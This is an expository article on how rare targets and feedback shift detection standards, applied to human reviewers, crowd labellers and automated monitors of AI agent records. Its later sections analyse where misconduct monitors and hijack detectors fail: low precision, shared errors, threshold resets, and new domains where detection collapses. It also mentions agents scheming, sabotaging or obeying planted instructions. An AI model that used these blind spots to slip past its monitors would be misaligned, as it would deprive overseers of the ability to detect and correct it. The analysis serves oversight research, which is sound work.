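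Both groups became more conservative with feedback when blast cells became rarer, although the professionals shifted less. Neither group shifted reliably without feedback. Among people who began without it, the average criterion moved slightly in the liberal direction, from 0.04 to −0.09 for novices and from 0.37 to 0.31 for professionals. The professionals began more conservative, perhaps because their work had taught them that blast cells are rare.

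More worryingly, people who began with feedback did not adjust when blast cells became more common. They finished the feedback part of the experiment at 20% prevalence and went straight on to images without feedback, half of which showed blast cells. The novices kept an average criterion of about 0.9 and showed no sign of relaxing it over the next 120 images. They could barely tell the two kinds of cell apart, with a d′ of roughly 0.7, so this criterion implies that they missed about 70% of the blast cells. The professionals also stayed conservative, at about 0.55.

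In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) examined this carry-over in more than 300,000 judgements of skin lesions by 803 app users. They decided whether each image showed a melanoma (a form of skin cancer) or a harmless mole. After a set of 80 images with feedback, people were less willing to call a lesion a melanoma in the next set if 20% of the images had been melanomas, and more willing if 50% had been. Sets without feedback had little or no influence on the next one. The carry-over was as strong in the second half of the next set as in the first, and it didn't measurably fade with the time between sets, which could be a day or more.

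Wolfe also found the usual conservative shift within the sets that had feedback. Without feedback, the average criterion fell from 0.34 at 50% prevalence to 0.31 at 20%, again a liberal change too small to distinguish from chance. With so much data, a large liberal shift would have been hard to miss.

A recent experiment comes closer to finding the opposite effect in visual search. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. With feedback, 106 people missed a larger share of the Ts when Ts were rare. Without feedback, 98 people missed about the same share at both levels but raised more false alarms when Ts were rare. Cox interprets this as concept change. However, if people had only become more willing to report a T, they should also have missed fewer Ts, and they didn't. The results come from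 a conference poster, so they deserve less weight than the full papers.

The liberal shift seems to depend on how vague the target is. It is clearest for blueness, threat and ethics, where people have to decide for themselves what counts, and weak or absent for cells, moles and road hazards, where someone else can say what the right answer is. No experiment has varied vagueness systematically, so this pattern is only suggestive. Expectations also matter, since people can become more conservative without any feedback if someone tells them that targets are rare.

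### Sixty-two comparisons

In their July 2026 meta-analysis, Caruso and colleagues examined the role of feedback across the wider literature on visual search. From 29 publications, they drew 62 comparisons between low prevalence (defined as 1% to 30%) and medium prevalence (40% to 60%).

Experiments differ in their tasks and in how much their volunteers vary, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale, Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

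**g = (average at medium prevalence − average at low prevalence) / standard deviation**

A higher criterion is more conservative, so g is negative if people demand more evidence when targets are rare. For example, if the average c is 0.2 at medium prevalence and 0.8 at low prevalence, and the standard deviation between people is one third, then g is (0.2 − 0.8) divided by one third, or −1.8.

The pooled result for the criterion was g = −1.80, the average shift mentioned earlier. This is on a different scale from c. In the road experiment, for instance, full feedback moved the cut-off by only 0.75 on the c scale. For sensitivity, g was 0.13, where a positive value means that people were better at telling targets from non-targets at medium prevalence. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.37, so there may be no difference.

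Criterion shifts varied a good deal across studies, and the researchers attribute about 64% of this variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. Even so, they expect 95% of comparable future studies to find a g between −3.50 and −0.10, which means at least a slight conservative shift. This forecast is for visual search and doesn't cover judging single dots or research proposals.

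On average, studies with trial-level feedback found shifts 0.97 larger than studies without feedback. The confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the effect of feedback could be very small or very large. The comparison is also between separate studies, which may have differed in other ways. The result is more convincing alongside the experiments by Lyu, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, which varied the feedback directly.

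The shift also grew with the size of the drop in prevalence, by 0.054 for each extra percentage point between the medium and low levels. With 50% as the medium level, a prevalence of 2% should therefore produce a shift almost 1 unit larger than a prevalence of 20% does, about as much as feedback adds. The researchers found no reliable effect of expertise, time limits or the kind of image. Feedback summarised at the end of a block made no detectable difference, but all six estimates for this kind of feedback came from a single publication.

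These figures also suggest that removing feedback would make the shift smaller but leave it well above zero. If the average shift across all studies is 1.80 and feedback adds about 0.97, then studies without feedback must have found an average shift of at least about 0.8. One likely reason is that people can often tell that targets are rare without feedback. They can recognise a T without anyone confirming it, and in some experiments the instructions say that targets will be rare.

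Small studies tend to report larger shifts, and this pattern is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013). Caruso and colleagues think it probably reflects differences in tasks and designs rather than weak results going unpublished. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, but it would take a great many unpublished results to reduce an average this large to zero.

The researchers conclude that the low-prevalence effect may be larger in laboratory experiments with constant feedback than in workplaces where people seldom find out whether they were right. The 2005 baggage experiment, with its 30% miss rate, gave feedback after every answer.

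### Telling people that they miss too much

If people become less willing to report a target because feedback shows them many false alarms and few misses, then telling them about extra misses should make them more willing, even if those misses never happened. Schwark and colleagues tested this in *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*. On a fifth of the displays without a target, the researchers told volunteers they had missed one. The volunteers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms.

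They were also earning and losing points, so the lie may not have been the only reason. Kunar and two colleagues removed the points in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In their first experiment, 60 people with no medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. At intervals, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. A second group read that they were missing about 16.5%, and a third got no feedback.

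People who believed they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than the other two groups, but they also raised more false alarms and took longer to answer "absent". Their sensitivity (d′) was no better. Praise made no difference to performance, although the people who got it reported the most motivation and effort, and those who believed they were doing badly reported the least.

The researchers then tried to reduce both kinds of error by telling people that they were also raising three times as many false alarms as others. The 20 people who got both criticisms raised more false alarms than the 20 who got no feedback, and they didn't miss reliably fewer cancers.

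Three further experiments, with 40 people each, tested honest encouragement. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses when people searched for letters, but not when they searched mammograms. Reading a passage about the harm of wrong diagnoses and the lives at stake reduced missed cancers, compared with reading a neutral passage, and false alarms did not measurably rise. People who read it were more willing to report a cancer and searched for longer. However, each group had only 20 people, and the effect of a message read once before a single session may not last through months of work.

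False feedback is a poor tool for a workplace. Lyu and colleagues doubt it would keep working once people knew it was unreliable. Planted cases can achieve something similar with honest feedback, since reviewers who overlook them learn about misses they really made.

### What reviewers of AI behaviour find out

If reviewers of AI records never learn whether their answers were right, these experiments predict a weaker drift towards "nothing here" than the baggage studies suggest, and perhaps none. They could even predict the opposite, because "serious misconduct" is no more clearly defined than "unethical research" and trivial incidents supply plenty of borderline cases. As serious incidents become rare, reviewers may start to report an agent's clumsy shortcut as sabotage.

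If a new model misbehaves less but reviewers widen their idea of misconduct, the number of reports may hardly fall, and the company could wrongly conclude that the model is no safer than the last one. Levari and colleagues raise the same concern about institutions that try to reduce social problems and don't notice when they succeed.

Over-reporting also adds many false alarms for each extra serious case it finds. Among the novices who began the blood-cell task without feedback, the criterion fell by 0.13 on average. Suppose a reviewer with d′ = 2, who started with a neutral cut-off, made the same shift when checking 10,000 records, 1% of which contained serious misconduct. The reviewer would catch about 3 more serious cases and raise about 330 more false alarms.

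Reviewers usually get some feedback, however. Investigators mostly look into the records that reviewers report, so reviewers hear about some of their false alarms but hardly any of their misses. Wolfe makes the same point about airport security, where screeners probably get no feedback when they miss a threat. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers who keep noticing that they braked unnecessarily may become less likely to respond to real hazards.

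None of these experiments gave people feedback only on their false alarms, so we don't know how strong its effect would be. On Lyu's account, it would make people stricter, because every correction would be a reason to report less. A company's reviewers could therefore drift markedly towards answering "nothing here", even though they almost never find out whether they were right to pass a record. The company could test this by comparing reviewers who are told about their false alarms with reviewers who aren't, using planted cases to measure what each group misses.

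Reviewers who train with feedback on records that are nearly all harmless may carry a strict standard for flagging into the real work. The blood-cell experiments suggest that they won't relax it if the next model misbehaves more often and nobody tells them what they are missing.

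## Crowds who label rare cells for AI training

Companies train classifiers, AI systems that sort items into categories, on examples that people have labelled. If the labellers overlook rare targets, a classifier may learn to overlook them too. The usual safeguard is to have several people label each item and use the majority's label. In March 2026, Gunnar Epping and colleagues reported two studies of how well this safeguard works when targets are rare. In both, people looked at pictures of white blood cells and decided which ones were blast cells.

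### Students who knew how rare the cells were

The first study reanalysed answers that Jennifer Trueblood's group had collected for *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (2021). In one experiment, 39 students each judged about 1,000 cells in blocks where 25%, 50% or 75% were blast cells. In another, 57 students started at 50% prevalence and then judged 960 more cells at either 10% or 90%. The students knew the proportion of blast cells in each block but got feedback only during practice, according to Trueblood's *Prevalence induced Biases in Medical Image Decision-making* (2019).

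The students still missed more blast cells when these were rarer. At 10% prevalence, the average student missed 51.1% of them. This is probably because the students knew the prevalence. The participants in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* didn't know it, and without feedback they did not become reliably stricter about what they called a blast cell.

Trueblood's group also tested 19 laboratory professionals, but only at 50% and 90% prevalence, so their data can't show how many rare blast cells a professional would miss. The results do suggest that prevalence affects professionals differently from students. The group modelled each judgement as evidence that builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, "blast" or "not blast". Prevalence could move the starting point, so that a person leans towards the common answer before looking at the cell, or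 it could change how the person reads the cell. Both would shift the criterion, c, so signal detection theory can't distinguish them. In the fitted models, the starting-point bias was stronger in students, while the bias in reading the cell was stronger in professionals.

Trueblood (2022), in *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making*, described trying to correct errors by replacing each answer with the one the same person gave for most similar-looking cells. This raised the students' accuracy by up to 6 percentage points but, at 50% prevalence, lowered the professionals' accuracy from 90% to between 84% and 86%. Trueblood's explanation is that students made more random errors, which their other answers could cancel, while professionals misread certain cells consistently.

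### When a majority does worse than one person

Suppose three people judge the same blast cell independently, and each has a probability m of missing it. The majority misses it if all three do, or if exactly two do:

**majority's miss rate = m³ + 3m²(1 − m)**

This is lower than m only if m is below one half. Above one half, the vote makes things worse, and adding people makes them worse still. The same calculation for larger groups gives these miss rates:

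| People voting | Each misses 30% | Each misses 51.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 51.1% |
| 3 | 22% | 51.6% |
| 7 | 13% | 52% |
| 101 | almost 0% | 59% |

Epping's team found this pattern when they drew one, three, five or seven of the students' answers for each image. Larger crowds made fewer errors of both kinds in almost every condition, but at 10% prevalence they missed more blast cells, and at 90% they raised more false alarms.

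The vote fails even in the table, which assumes complete independence. The team describes a shared bias as a breach of the independence that voting relies on, but the bias is enough by itself if everyone demands so much evidence that each person misses more than half of the targets. The searcher from the first worked example, with d′ = 2 and a prevalence of 1%, misses 90% of targets when maximising accuracy. A majority vote of seven such people would miss 99.7%.

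If those seven people could instead add up their evidence before anyone applied a cut-off, and their perceptual errors were independent, their combined d′ would be √7 times as large as one person's, or about 5.3. A group that maximised accuracy would then miss only about 4% of targets. Most of the loss comes from turning each person's evidence into a yes or a no before combining it.

A group can miss fewer targets by requiring fewer votes. If a single "present" answer out of seven were enough, the same people would miss 49% of targets, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined radiologists' readings of mammograms using either majority voting or a quorum, which sets the required number of votes separately. With either rule, groups found more cancers than single radiologists did. Majority voting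 can therefore work well in a search for something rare, as long as the individuals aren't too reluctant to answer "present".

The right number of votes to require depends on prevalence and on how bad each error is, just as an individual's cut-off does. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this with 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Setting the required number according to how bad each error was, instead of using a simple majority, reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Allowing for the models' tendency to make the same mistakes reduced it further, to 50.77.

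A crowd can have high overall accuracy and still miss many rare cells. Trueblood's 2022 talk reported "almost perfect accuracy" for groups of about ten people in the blood-cell experiments. But at 10% prevalence, a crowd that missed half of the blast cells and raised no false alarms would label 95% of the images correctly. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*. They prove that a growing crowd of independent voters is sure to become reliable if its members' rates of correct answers average more than 50% in each category separately, so high accuracy on healthy cells doesn't make up for low accuracy on blast cells.

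### Cells that fool everyone

Voting may not help even when the average miss rate is well below one half. If each person misses 5% of the obvious blast cells and 55% of the subtle ones, and there are equally many of each, the average miss rate is 30%. A majority vote of seven people would find nearly all of the obvious cells but miss 61% of the subtle ones, so it would still miss 30% overall, at seven times the cost of one person.

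Li and Hai derive a general limit for errors that overlap in this way. If each voter is right with probability p, and ρ measures how strongly their underlying judgements move together, then even an infinitely large majority has an error rate of

**Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)**

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve back into standard deviations. The average ρ between openly available models from different families was about 0.6. At that level, voters who are each wrong 20% of the time would still be wrong about 14% of the time as a crowd of unlimited size.

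Crowds often beat individuals. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, a simple vote among users of an app was correct on 78.2% of images, while a single dermatologist was correct on 74.7%. Giving more weight to the better performers added another 3 or 4 percentage points. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't show how many cancers the crowd missed.

### A contest with balanced feedback

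Epping's team ran their second study as a field experiment on DiagnosUs, the app that supplied Wolfe with judgements of skin lesions. Its users compete to label medical images, and the best performers win small cash prizes, in this case up to $30. The 290 participants each judged at least 200 images. The researchers wanted labels for two-thirds of the images, and 20% of these showed blast cells in every version of the contest. The other third were test images with known answers, mixed in at random. Participants got feedback only on the test images, and only these counted towards the prizes.

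The researchers varied how common blast cells were in the test images (20% or 50%) and how participants answered (yes or no, or the probability that the cell was a blast cell). When blast cells made up 20% of the test images, participants missed about 35% to 40% of the blast cells they were labelling and had a false-alarm rate of about 10% to 15%. At 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. The change carried over to images on which participants got no feedback.

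Besides changing the feedback, balancing the test images raised the share of blast cells from 20% to 30% of all the images participants saw. The prizes also rewarded a stricter cut-off when fewer of the test images showed blast cells. The experiment shows that a company can shift its labellers' standard by changing the test images, but it does not show whether people responded to the corrections, the extra blast cells or the prizes.

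To make a crowd label, the researchers drew nine answers for each image. If nine people each missed 35% to 40% of blast cells independently, the majority answer would miss between 17% and 27%. When labellers gave yes-or-no answers and blast cells made up 20% of the test images, the crowd missed about 28%, probably because many people missed some of the same cells.

### Asking for probabilities

A majority vote counts a barely sure answer the same as a certain one. Suppose three people put the probability of skin cancer at 45%, 40% and 95%. Two of the three would vote "harmless", but the average is 60%. *Crowdsourcing a labeled dataset using binary choices versus probability judgments* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2023) compared voting with averaging probabilities, using 400 online workers who judged blood cells. Individuals were right 66.3% of the time whether they gave yes-or-no answers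 or probabilities. Crowd labels were right 82.9% of the time with yes-or-no answers and 88.2% with averaged probabilities.

In the DiagnosUs experiment, using probabilities also reduced crowds' misses. When blast cells made up 20% of the test images, individuals missed about as many whether they gave probabilities or votes, but averaging a crowd's probabilities led to far fewer misses than counting its votes.

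The researchers then recalibrated the probabilities, using answers to the test images to correct people who were consistently too high or too low. If p is the stated probability and q the corrected one, the formula is

**ln[q/(1 − q)] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β**

Here β moves all the answers up or down, and α spreads them out or pulls them together. With α = 1 and β = 1.1, for example, the odds triple and a stated probability of 30% becomes 56%.

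Correcting each person separately raised individuals' miss rate to about 60% and lowered their false-alarm rate to about 3%. The researchers suspect there were too few test images per person for a stable correction. But the rule for the best cut-off predicts almost the same result. A 37% miss rate and a 12% false-alarm rate imply a d′ of about 1.5. At 20% prevalence, someone with that d′ who maximised accuracy would miss about 57% and have a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The correction may therefore have worked as intended, since it was meant to make the probabilities accurate rather than to find more blast cells.

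Averaging these corrected answers didn't help, and the crowd still missed about 55% of the blast cells, because each person had already allowed for their rarity. Suppose nine people each independently see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. At 20% prevalence, each should put the probability of a blast cell at 33%, so the average is also 33%. But the nine pieces of evidence together have a likelihood ratio of 512, which makes the true probability about 99%. In one sample of the crowd's labels, about three-quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% showed blast cells.

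A second correction, applied to the crowd's averages, solved most of this. The miss rate fell to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. In 1,000 images, 200 of them blast cells, the crowd would miss about 18 blast cells and raise about 24 false alarms, while voting would miss about 56. The recalibrated crowd raised more false alarms than the other crowds whose test images were 20% blast cells. But its miss rate fell steeply as the crowd grew, so adding people was worthwhile again.

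Recalibration needs items with known answers that resemble the other items, including in how often targets appear. Balanced test images can therefore mislead anyone who uses them to estimate probabilities in the real work, though they are good for giving feedback. Epping's team recommends separate sets, one with realistic prevalence to measure performance and another to give feedback.

### What the classifiers learned

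The researchers trained an image classifier on each kind of crowd label and tested it against the true answers on images it had not seen. The classifiers' errors largely followed the crowds'. When the labels came from votes and 20% of the test images were blast cells, the labels missed 28% of the blast cells and the classifiers missed 24%. With that feedback, the classifiers trained on the recalibrated crowd labels missed the fewest blast cells. However, the classifiers' probabilities were less accurate than those in their training labels.

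A classifier can miss less than its labels do because it also learns from similar cells that people labelled correctly. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) contains a formula for this. If label errors are random within each category, a classifier that learns the labels perfectly will give each image the probability

**labels' false-alarm rate + (1 − labels' miss rate − labels' false-alarm rate) × true probability**

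A classifier trained on these labels gives an unmistakable blast cell a probability of 1 minus the labels' miss rate. If the labels miss 28% of blast cells, that probability is 72%, and with a cut-off of 50% the classifier still answers "blast". If they miss 55%, the probability falls to 45%, and the classifier answers "not blast" for even the clearest blast cell. The images stay in the right order as long as the labels' miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to less than 1, so lowering the cut-off would recover many of the missed blast cells.

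Real labelling errors follow patterns, and a classifier can't correct a mistake that people make consistently. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers relabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy before training classifiers on medical images. When the images revealed little about which group a patient belonged to, the classifiers' accuracy did not measurably fall. The easier it was to tell the groups apart, the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled group, because a classifier could learn to give the signs of disease less weight in those patients.

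For AI conduct, this suggests that labellers may do little damage to a classifier if they miss a few serious cases at random. It is more dangerous if they habitually label a whole type of misconduct as harmless, because the classifier can learn that consistent pattern.

### Labelling AI conduct as safe or unsafe

Small groups of people already label some AI conduct. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people labelled each sample of what an AI agent had thought or done. All three agreed on 165 samples, split two to one on 67 and gave three different answers on 11. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people judged whether an agent had behaved safely and agreed on 128 of 160 records. The two people who checked records for *LPS-Bench* (2026) agreed on 210 of 216.

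High agreement suggests that the instructions define "unsafe" clearly, but it is weak evidence that people catch rare cases. Two searchers with d′ = 2 who maximise accuracy at 1% prevalence would agree on 99.7% of records, even though each would miss 90% of the serious ones. Leaving out the records people disagree on, which are the ones they found hardest to judge, makes labels look better still. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, an AI judge matched 78.1% of the individual human labels, but 85.2% of the labels on which both people agreed.

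AI models can take the place of the crowd. For *AgentDoG* (2026), four models labelled each record safe or unsafe, and people stepped in only to settle ties. If three of the four misread a serious case, it would enter the data as safe without a person having judged it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information such a panel provides. For k models whose errors have an average correlation r, the number of effective votes is

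**k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

In Kohli's study, nine models judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or had no bearing on another. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. At the same correlation, four models' votes would be equivalent to about 1.8. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

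None of these projects tested whether labellers become stricter as serious misconduct becomes rarer, and the blood-cell experiments can't settle the question. Judging a cell takes a second or two, and specialists can say what it is, whereas a record of an agent's work can be long, and people may disagree about whether the agent did anything wrong even after reading all of it. The prevalences also differ. At 20% prevalence, the recalibrated crowd's error rates mean that about 88% of its "blast" labels are right. If the same error rates somehow held at 1% prevalence, only about 23% of those labels would be right.

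Asking reviewers of AI conduct for a probability instead of a verdict would take little effort, and it would preserve the doubts of a reviewer whom the majority would have outvoted. Recalibrating those probabilities would be harder, because it requires records with known answers, in which serious misconduct is about as common as in the real records. A company that doesn't know how common it is could still look more closely at any record in which at least one reviewer thought serious misconduct was likely.

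## Automated monitors and the alerts they pass to people

AI agents produce more records than any company could pay people to read. An automated monitor usually screens the records first, and reviewers mostly see the ones it flags. This should reduce the problem of rarity, because serious misconduct is more common among flagged records than among all records. The size of the reduction depends mainly on how often the monitor raises false alarms.

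### A thousand alerts and none at the highest level

OpenAI released figures for an automated monitor in March 2026. By then, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company had run it for five months on tens of millions of records of AI agents writing code inside OpenAI. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff for review. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke misbehaviour to test the defences. No real conversation triggered the highest-severity alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

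A thousand moderate alerts in five months is about seven a day, or at most one for every 10,000 records, so they can hardly have overwhelmed the reviewers. The tests also made misbehaviour more common among the alerts, much as fictitious bombs make threats more common for airport screeners.

The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret. Suppose that n serious cases occurred, and that the monitor gives each one a probability h of a top-level alert. If the monitor's successes are independent, the probability of seeing no such alert is

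**(1 − h)ⁿ**

If the monitor catches 90% of serious cases, it would miss two out of two only 1% of the time, so an absence of serious alerts is good evidence that there were few or no serious cases. If it catches 20%, it would miss five out of five 33% of the time. If it can't recognise a whole type of misconduct, it will produce no alerts for that type, however many cases there are. The monitor may also have flagged a serious case but graded it moderate, which leaves the reviewer to notice how serious it is.

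OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others they hadn't. This check is reassuring about misbehaviour that people notice. But no real conversation, reported or not, reached the highest level, so the comparison can't show how often the monitor would recognise a grave case as grave.

### Sampling what the monitor did not flag

Somebody has to examine records that the monitor did not flag to find out whether it missed signs of danger or there were none. Pinterest does something similar for posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples what users saw each day, regardless of how the company's enforcement software classified it, and then uses a language model to label the sample.

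Simple random sampling is impractical for very rare targets. If one record in a million contained serious misconduct, even a perfect reviewer would need about 3 million random records for a 95% chance of seeing a case. Pinterest's system therefore picks suspicious-looking items more often but leaves every item some chance of selection. To correct for this, it weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with ten times the usual chance counts one-tenth as much. Poor suspicion scores make the estimate less precise but not systematically wrong.

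The labeller's errors need a separate correction. If r is the labeller's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate, then

**true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)**

If a labeller flags 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, a measured prevalence of 0.19% means a true prevalence of 0.1%. More than half of the flagged items are harmless. At a true prevalence of one in a million, correcting the measured figure this way becomes useless, because nobody could measure the rate of false flags accurately enough. People would have to check each flagged item.

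False alarms push the estimate up, so Dobi and colleagues treat a sudden rise as suspect until specialists have checked it. This makes sense for their purpose, but a company that did the same with AI misconduct would check rises more carefully than falls, even though a fall could mean that its monitor had stopped detecting some of the misconduct.

### Ten serious cases in ten million records

Even a monitor that misses almost nothing can leave its reviewers searching for something rare. Suppose a monitor checks ten million records, ten of which contain serious misconduct. If it catches 99% of the serious cases and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it will flag about ten serious cases and 10,000 harmless records.

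An alert from this monitor has a likelihood ratio (the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate) of 990. By Bayes' rule, it raises the odds of serious misconduct from one in a million to about one in 1,000. Even so, the reviewers are searching at about a tenth of the lowest prevalence in the 2005 baggage experiment.

The company finds a case only if the monitor flags it and the reviewer recognises it, so the share it finds is the product of their two hit rates. If reviewers missed 30% of the cases, as the 2005 volunteers did at 1% prevalence, the company would find about seven of the ten. If they did as badly as the smartphone players did with their rarest items, it would find fewer than three. Replacing the monitor with a perfect one would add at most a tenth of a case. Staff can also see a warning and fail to act on it, as happened at OpenAI in June and July 2026.

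Each alert also takes work. OpenAI's customer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, says a flag means only that somebody needs to review what the agent did. Monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. When it stops an agent, the customer has to compare the agent's actions with the intended work. If that takes five minutes per alert, 10,000 alerts would take one person nearly five months of full-time work.

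More layers of automation can reduce the number of alerts that reach people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four layers before the human response: activation probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity), an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

Suppose each of four layers examines only what the previous one passed on, catches 95% of serious cases and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If their errors were independent, about eight of the ten serious cases would reach people, along with only about 60 false alarms. Reviewers would then search at a prevalence above 10%, but would never see the other two cases. In practice, the layers would probably make some of the same errors, so more serious cases and more false alarms would get through.

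OpenAI also lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, red-teaming, and audits of current internal traffic. The audits could help clarify what "none" means, provided they include records that no layer flagged. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presented monitoring as one of several ways to measure alignment, each with its own limits.

### Good rankings, poor alerts

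The monitor in the example has a d′ of about 5.4, higher than that of any searcher discussed so far. Real detectors can score well in a test and still produce mostly false alarms when their targets are rare.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors that read the record of an agent's actions to find agents that have followed instructions planted by an outsider. This is a different problem from detecting an agent that misbehaves by itself. In 11 earlier evaluations that the paper examines, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

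One of their own detectors had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879 on a set of synthetic records, meaning that it scored a hijacked record higher than a harmless one about 88% of the time. The researchers set its threshold to catch 80% of the hijacked records in the training data. In the test, it caught 77% and had a false-alarm rate of 19%. If 2% of records were hijacked, 1,000 records would contain 20 hijacks. The detector would find about 15 of them and raise 188 false alarms, so its precision, the share of alerts that are true, would be 0.076. At a prevalence of 0.1%, precision would fall to 0.004, or one true alert in 250.

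Precision also depended on how hard the harmless records were to classify. The detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless records, but 39% of those that were hard to classify. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless records were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard. Trivial incidents could lower a misconduct monitor's precision in the same way, because an agent that ignores a minor instruction is harder to distinguish from a saboteur than an agent that does nothing wrong.

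Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for using a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request. In a collection of recorded agent runs, AlignmentCheck with an open model flagged 90% of hijacked records and 17% of harmless ones, which implies a precision of 0.096 at 2% prevalence. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the false-alarm rate on these records fell to 4% and precision rose to 0.32. But on the synthetic records, Claude's false-alarm rate was 31% and its precision was only 0.054. A monitor's error rates on one set of records may therefore be a poor guide to its error rates on another.

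*PreAct-Bench* (2026) comes closer to misconduct by the agent itself. It contains 1,000 short synthetic records, half of which lead up to an unethical act, such as rigging university admissions. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must predict how the record ends. To allow for rarity, the researchers calculated precision at 8% prevalence. They took that figure from the share of chatbot requests that are malicious and acknowledge that it is only a stand-in for the rate of AI misbehaviour.

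The table shows results for some of the models, the false-alarm rates those results imply, and the precision the models would have if one record in 1,000 led to misconduct.

| Monitor | Miss rate | Precision at 8% | Implied false-alarm rate | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% | 14% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 27% | 89% | 0.8% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 52% | 88% | 0.6% | 8% |
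| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% | none seen | unknown |

The researchers set targets of a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, and no model met both. GPT-5.4's perfect precision may not hold in a larger sample. The benchmark had about 500 harmless records, so a model with a false-alarm rate of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. At 0.1% prevalence, only about one in ten of that model's alerts would be correct.

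When the Qwen models reasoned before answering, they missed more and raised fewer false alarms. The criterion c rose from about 0.9 to 1.3 for the larger model and from about 0.5 to 1.1 for a smaller one. These estimates assume equal-width curves. So a model's standard can become stricter for reasons unrelated to how often it encounters misconduct. An AI judge classified the reasoning behind the misses and seldom attributed them to too high a standard of proof. More often, the model had relied on a formal procedure or judged each step separately.

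People did better than most of the models on samples from the benchmark, but misconduct was common in those samples too, so their scores may overstate how well they would do with a real queue of alerts.

### Who moves the threshold

A monitor with fixed settings that assesses each record separately is as likely to flag a given record after a million harmless ones as it was at the start. A language model's answers can vary a little when it assesses the same record again. In a check by Abbasi and colleagues, AlignmentCheck reached the same conclusion about 97% of the time. But such variation is random, whereas people who see few targets become less likely to report one.

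The people who run the monitor can still change its threshold. If they raise it because they can't keep up with the alerts, it will take more evidence to trigger one. Volunteers make the same shift when targets are rare, but here it is set by policy and affects every record at once.

The cost depends on how good the monitor is. For the ten million records in the example, the bell-curve model gives these numbers:

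| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Serious cases flagged if d′ = 5.4 | Serious cases flagged if d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 7.5 | 0.4 |

Cutting the better monitor's alerts by nine-tenths loses only about a third of a case and raises the prevalence reviewers see from 0.1% to nearly 1%. If reviewers missed 30% of the cases instead of 73%, the company would find between six and seven serious cases instead of fewer than three. A stricter threshold could therefore catch more misconduct. With the weaker monitor, the same cut in alerts loses half of the flagged cases before any person sees them. Real evidence may not follow a bell curve this far from the average, so staff would have to measure the loss using known serious cases.

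Results can also change when the threshold stays the same, because the agents change. Abbasi and colleagues tested their detectors on fields of work left out of the training data, such as banking and email, where the tools were also new. At its original threshold, the detector with the area of 0.879 wrongly flagged 50% to 72% of harmless records. Another, which reads the text of each step, caught 80% of hijacks in the standard test but only 35% in banking and 62% in email.

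The researchers then reset thresholds to return the alert rate to its original level. This reduced false alarms, but at 2% prevalence a detector caught only 12% to 27% of hijacks, down from 68% in the standard test. Staff who aim for a constant number of alerts could make the same mistake without noticing, because the number of alerts would look normal even with most of the true ones gone.

### Telling a model that misconduct is rare

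People become less willing to report a target partly because they learn that targets are rare. A company could give an AI monitor the same information with one sentence in its instructions. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested how such a sentence affects a different judgement, whether a person or an AI wrote a German text.

The experiment, reported in November, used six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. Post-training turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. The instructions gave the share of texts written by AI as 20%, 50% or 80%.

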